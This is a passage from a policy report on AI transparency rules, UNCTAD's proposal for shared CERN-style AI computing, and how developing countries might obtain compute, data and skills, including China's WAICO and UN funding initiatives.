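|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework for the G7's Hiroshima code | Developers, deployers and other AI organisations that volunteer | How they manage risks, to the public | None |
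| EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Companies that supply these models in the EU | A public summary of training data, and technical files for regulators. For the most powerful models, also serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, with the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million | Safety plans and model reports to the public, and serious incidents to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
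| UN AI Environmental Transparency Initiative | Major AI companies that volunteer | Carbon, water and land footprints, to the public | None |

None of them requires a company to publish how its systems affect workers or borrowers in a particular developing country.

The OECD framework is the easiest for an outsider to use. It began in February 2025, and the OECD publishes each response in full. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that promised to take part in the first round. It also notes that a listing is not an endorsement or certification. A regulator in Malawi could therefore read how a company describes its own risk management, but would have to trust that the description is accurate.

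The OECD's analysis of the responses found that smaller developers tend to share risk information directly in contracts with clients, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). A lender that is a client might then see information that its regulator does not. In May 2026, the OECD introduced a shorter process to help small and medium-sized firms take part. However, the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* limits participation to organisations based in places that meet certain conditions.

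The EU and California can punish companies, but they designed their rules for other purposes. The EU's technical files go to European authorities, so regulators elsewhere get little more than the public summary. California's SB 53 concentrates on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and lets companies black out trade secrets in what they publish. Its safety plans would help a government worried about the most powerful models, but would not help Malawi's central bank decide whether a lender treats women fairly. The EU classes credit scoring as a high-risk use and sets separate rules for it, but those rules protect people in Europe.

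The UN's initiative is the closest to ordinary ESG reporting. Guterres proposed it in London on 23 June 2026, asking every major AI company to publish its full environmental impact and to run all its data centres on renewable energy by 2030 (United Nations' *LONDON / GUTERRES CLIMATE AND ENERGY*). The figures should be comparable across companies, according to UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026). The initiative is voluntary, and Guterres's successor will have to decide whether to pursue it.

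Many companies would have to disclose much more than they do now. As of August, OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed their greenhouse gas emissions, Raimonde and Maxwell reported. Another Californian law, SB 253, was due to require companies with revenue above $1 billion to start disclosing theirs in November. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from others, so they may be able to count most of their emissions as their suppliers' and delay reporting them until 2027.

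The large technology companies publish more, but they choose different measures. Of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, only Meta reports the water that power stations use to generate its electricity, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026). The researcher Alex de Vries-Gao calculated that this was about 24 times the water used at Meta's own data centres. Because Meta discloses more, a reader comparing the companies' headline figures could conclude that it is the most wasteful. Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, told Axios that the company would like a common standard.

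Developing countries need figures for each site as much as they need the standard. A government deciding whether to let a company build a data centre in a dry region needs to know how much water similar sites use, which it cannot work out from a worldwide total. Microsoft has begun to publish water and power figures for individual sites.

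## How would developing countries get computing power, data and skills?

UNCTAD wants developing countries to share computers that few of them could afford alone, and to get data, software and training through international programmes. By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have announced funding for the shared computing facility. The UN was assembling a network of training centres, and China had founded an international AI organisation in Shanghai. Some development experts think poor countries should concentrate on using AI that others have built.

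### The CERN model

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs the world's largest particle physics laboratory, on the French-Swiss border. European governments founded it in 1954 because none could easily afford the machines alone. Its member states pay according to their national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and Bulgaria very little, but each has one vote on the governing council. Physicists from all over the world use the equipment.

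According to UNCTAD, few countries or institutions can afford the hardware and data centres that AI requires. It thinks a shared facility would let researchers without these resources do advanced work, and would offset some of the power of the large technology companies.

UNCTAD points out that computing is easier to spread across countries than CERN's main accelerator, a ring 27 kilometres round. It suggests several centres in different countries, with fast networks between them and common technical and security standards. A researcher in Malawi could then run a project on machines in Kenya. Governments would have less reason to fight over who hosts the facility, and a country with its own centre could keep sensitive records at home. However, chips training one large model must constantly exchange results, and long distances slow them down, so linked centres would suit many small projects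 better than a single enormous one.

Grynspan's own version, in her October 2025 speech, was more regional. She called CERN "a joint capacity for Europe" and said that countries that cannot each build AI infrastructure could share some of it by region. A dozen neighbours could agree on this more easily than 193 governments, but a poor region would have less money to pool. Central Africa, for example, has no country as rich as Germany, which pays a fifth of CERN's budget.

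When she spoke, governments were still negotiating the conference's outcome document, the Geneva Consensus. They adopted it two days later, according to UNCTAD's *Report of the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development* (2026). UNCTAD's *From divides to dialogue* (2025) reports that the facility came up at the conference's ministerial roundtables. UNCTAD's summary of the Geneva Consensus mentions growing digital divides but not the facility, so if governments endorsed the idea, UNCTAD did not present that as a main result.

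### What UNCTAD leaves undecided

UNCTAD gives the facility only a few paragraphs. It does not estimate the cost, say who would pay or explain how to divide the computing time.

CERN's funding is only a partial model for shared AI computing, because CERN's members are mostly rich countries whose own scientists use the laboratory. The countries that most need shared AI computing are the least able to fund it, so rich governments, companies or foundations would have to pay for much of it. The UN is unlikely to have the money. Global Policy Forum's *UNCTAD 16 conference in Geneva* describes a severe funding crisis across the UN system at the time of the conference.

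Governments would disagree about how to divide the computing time. If countries got time in proportion to what they paid, India and Brazil might take most of it. If every country got an equal share, those with few AI researchers would leave some of theirs unused. A competition on scientific merit would favour the strongest universities. Governments would also have to decide whether companies could use the facility. That question matters less at CERN, because start-ups would find it much harder to make money from particle collisions than from free computing time.

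The chips could be hard to get. By UNCTAD's figures, the American company Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, in late 2024. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* explains that the United States requires government approval for exports of advanced chips to restricted buyers. A facility open to every UN member would be open to China, Russia and Iran, so the US government might block chip exports to it unless it excluded those countries. Chinese chips are a possible alternative, but China also restricts exports of rare earths and the technology for processing them.

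Hardware also ages much faster in AI than in physics. CERN's main accelerator started up in 2008, and CERN plans to run it into the 2040s. AI chips fall behind newer models within a few years, so a donor that paid only for the first set would leave the host countries with obsolete machines.

### What a small shared cluster might cost

As a rough illustration, suppose 20 countries shared 1,000 AI chips across five centres. At an assumed $60,000 per chip, including servers, networking, cooling and buildings, the total cost would be $60 million.

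| Yearly cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing equipment | All of it every five years | $12 million |
| Electricity | 1.5 kilowatts per chip, all year, at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour | $2 million |
| Staff | 50 people at $60,000 each | $3 million |
| **Total** | | **$17 million** |

If the countries paid equally, each would owe $850,000 a year. If they paid according to national income, as CERN's members do, the poorest would owe much less.

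A typical project might use 64 chips for a week to adapt an open model to a local language. If the chips were busy 80% of the time, the cluster could run about 650 such projects a year, or around 32 per country. It could not train a rival to the most advanced models, which companies train on tens of thousands of chips or more.

Private spending is far larger. Businesses worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, according to a figure UNCTAD cites, or about $17 million every 26 minutes. That was before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

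The cluster would also do little about the wider shortage of infrastructure. Tomas Lamanauskas of the International Telecommunication Union said at the UNCTAD16 roundtables that Africa has less than 1% of the world's data capacity. He said that closing its infrastructure gap would require $2.6 trillion in investment by 2030.

### Data, open models and technical help

UNCTAD treats the facility as part of a larger plan for digital public infrastructure. This means shared systems, such as those for identity, payments and data exchange, that governments and businesses can build services on. In Togo, one such system delivered pandemic aid to about 450,000 people within a week. In Estonia, another lets electricity consumers, distributors and producers securely exchange the kind of data an AI system would need to forecast demand.

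UNCTAD wants countries to add fast networks, data storage and on-demand computing power for AI. A country could begin with the parts it needs most. For example, it might start with data exchange and rent computing power from a private company until it had enough users to justify its own.

UNCTAD also proposes linking scattered collections of open data and open-source AI. Anyone can reuse open data or download and adapt an open model. With common standards, a developer could search many collections at once, and trusted hubs would check their quality and security. UNCTAD notes that most new open-data platforms for AI come from private companies, including Microsoft and Amazon.

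Linking the collections will not help much where nobody has gathered the data. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026) argues that countries without the means to collect and manage representative data stay dependent on foreign systems that may suit them poorly. For example, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that AI models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. The UN's Scientific Panel, which published a brief on building AI capacity in November 2026, sees value in countries testing AI systems in their own languages to find out where they fail. Text and recordings in those languages may be among the most useful things a poor country could contribute to a shared collection.

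People need skills to use computing power and data, so UNCTAD proposes a global hub for technical assistance. The model is the UN Climate Technology Centre and Network, which gives developing countries advice, training and information on climate technology through a network of experts.

The hub would supply expertise and the facility would supply computers. A health ministry that wanted AI to read chest X-rays could ask the hub for a specialist to help it choose and test a system, then use the facility to adapt the system to local patients. The hub would be cheaper and quicker to set up, because it needs no advanced chips or export licences.

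### South–South cooperation

UNCTAD wants the more technologically advanced developing countries to help the others through regional innovation hubs, networks of experts and joint research. It also suggests that countries negotiate with cloud companies as a group. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft control more than two thirds of the global cloud market, so a small country buying alone has little influence over price or terms.

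At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that sales contracts for foreign AI models should let buyers cut off the model in an emergency. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and would struggle to win that clause by itself, but the Caribbean countries might win it together.

UNCTAD also suggests adding AI technology and services to existing trade agreements. For example, an agreement could let a Kenyan company that uses AI to detect crop disease sell its service in neighbouring countries under one set of data rules.

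UNCTAD gives several examples of cooperation that has already begun:

- The BRICS group of large emerging economies has formed an AI study group.
- ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, started work in 2024 to build AI skills across the region.
- China included AI in its 2025–2027 action plan with African countries.
- The Artificial Intelligence for Development programme in Africa has set up four research networks and supports two university laboratories, as well as policy research in East and West Africa.

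The African programme is the most concrete of the four. UNCTAD describes groups and plans for the other three but reports no results, and none of the four is a shared computing centre.

### China's new organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, and its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair.

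The next day, China promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, according to China Economic Net's *New AI initiatives create 'window of opportunity' for developing countries* (2026). If the 118 countries shared them equally, each would get eight or nine places a year. That could be enough to train a useful group of officials, but too few to train a country's engineers.

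China may help more through its open models. António Guterres called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success" in his Shanghai speech, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026). A government that has downloaded an open model can keep running it even if it falls out with Beijing or Washington, which is much safer than relying on a service that a foreign company can switch off.

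These countries could replace dependence on American companies with dependence on China. They would still need chips, updates and technical support, and China would be both WAICO's host and its members' main supplier. Joining WAICO could give countries some influence over China's programmes, but the organisation is too new to tell. Jason Slater of the UN Industrial Development Organization said that UN bodies would partner with WAICO, but also that "we will wait and see".

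One way to limit the risk is to keep access to both sides. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. A country that can buy from both depends less on either, as long as neither makes it choose between them.

### Who has offered money?

Hickok and colleagues write that Guterres announced two UN initiatives at the Global Dialogue in July. A Global Fund for AI is meant to help developing countries build capacity, and the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building brings together training and research centres.

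The network has made more progress than the fund. By mid-July, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for it. The network resembles UNCTAD's hub, and governments can join by nominating an existing institute. The fund needs new money, and Guterres was still describing it as a proposal at the Barbados summit on 23 November. No government or company appears to have publicly pledged a sum to either.

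Participants at the same summit proposed something similar to Grynspan's regional version of the facility. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's final document urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South.

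### Should poor countries build AI or adopt it?

In November 2026, the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, argued in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that governments with high debts have little room for costly AI industrial policies, such as subsidies for a domestic AI industry. These governments also often measure the full cost to their budgets poorly. The Center thinks they would gain more by improving governance and helping businesses use existing AI productively.

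In *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, the World Bank similarly recommends adapting cheap "small AI" for specific tasks instead of building the most advanced models. It also warns about the tax breaks that governments offer to attract data centres. One tax holiday for foreign cloud and data-centre companies runs until 2047. If countries keep outbidding each other, the public may carry much of the risk while the companies take much of the profit.

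Cost is a strong argument against a poor country building a large data centre of its own. A clinic that rents an AI service pays only for what it uses, whereas a government data centre costs nearly as much when it is idle. Many countries also have more basic shortages, such as electricity and internet access, that would limit the use of either option.

UNCTAD accepts that supporting AI adoption may be more feasible in the short term. But it argues that countries also need long-term plans to steer their own AI development, because latecomers may otherwise have few options left. A foreign company has little reason to improve its model in a language with few paying customers, and a foreign government can restrict access to the model.

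Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, gives a different reason for developing countries to do more than adopt AI. He argues that if AI and robots come to drive growth, their owners will get rich, so poor countries should help their firms own more of these machines. He assumes this future without predicting it. He advises countries to encourage firms to invest, which is closer to the Center for Global Development's emphasis on business conditions than to the idea of a publicly owned facility.

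Sharing weakens the objection about cost. Arab News' *How developing countries can make the most of AI* argues that innovating together is cost-effective for the Global South because many of its countries face similar diseases and climate risks. The imaginary cluster would cost each country $850,000 a year, which even a heavily indebted government might be able to pay. At $17 million a year in total, each hour of work by one chip would cost about $2.40. If the 20 countries could rent similar chips from a cloud company for less, the main reason left to build would be to have computers that no foreign supplier could switch off.
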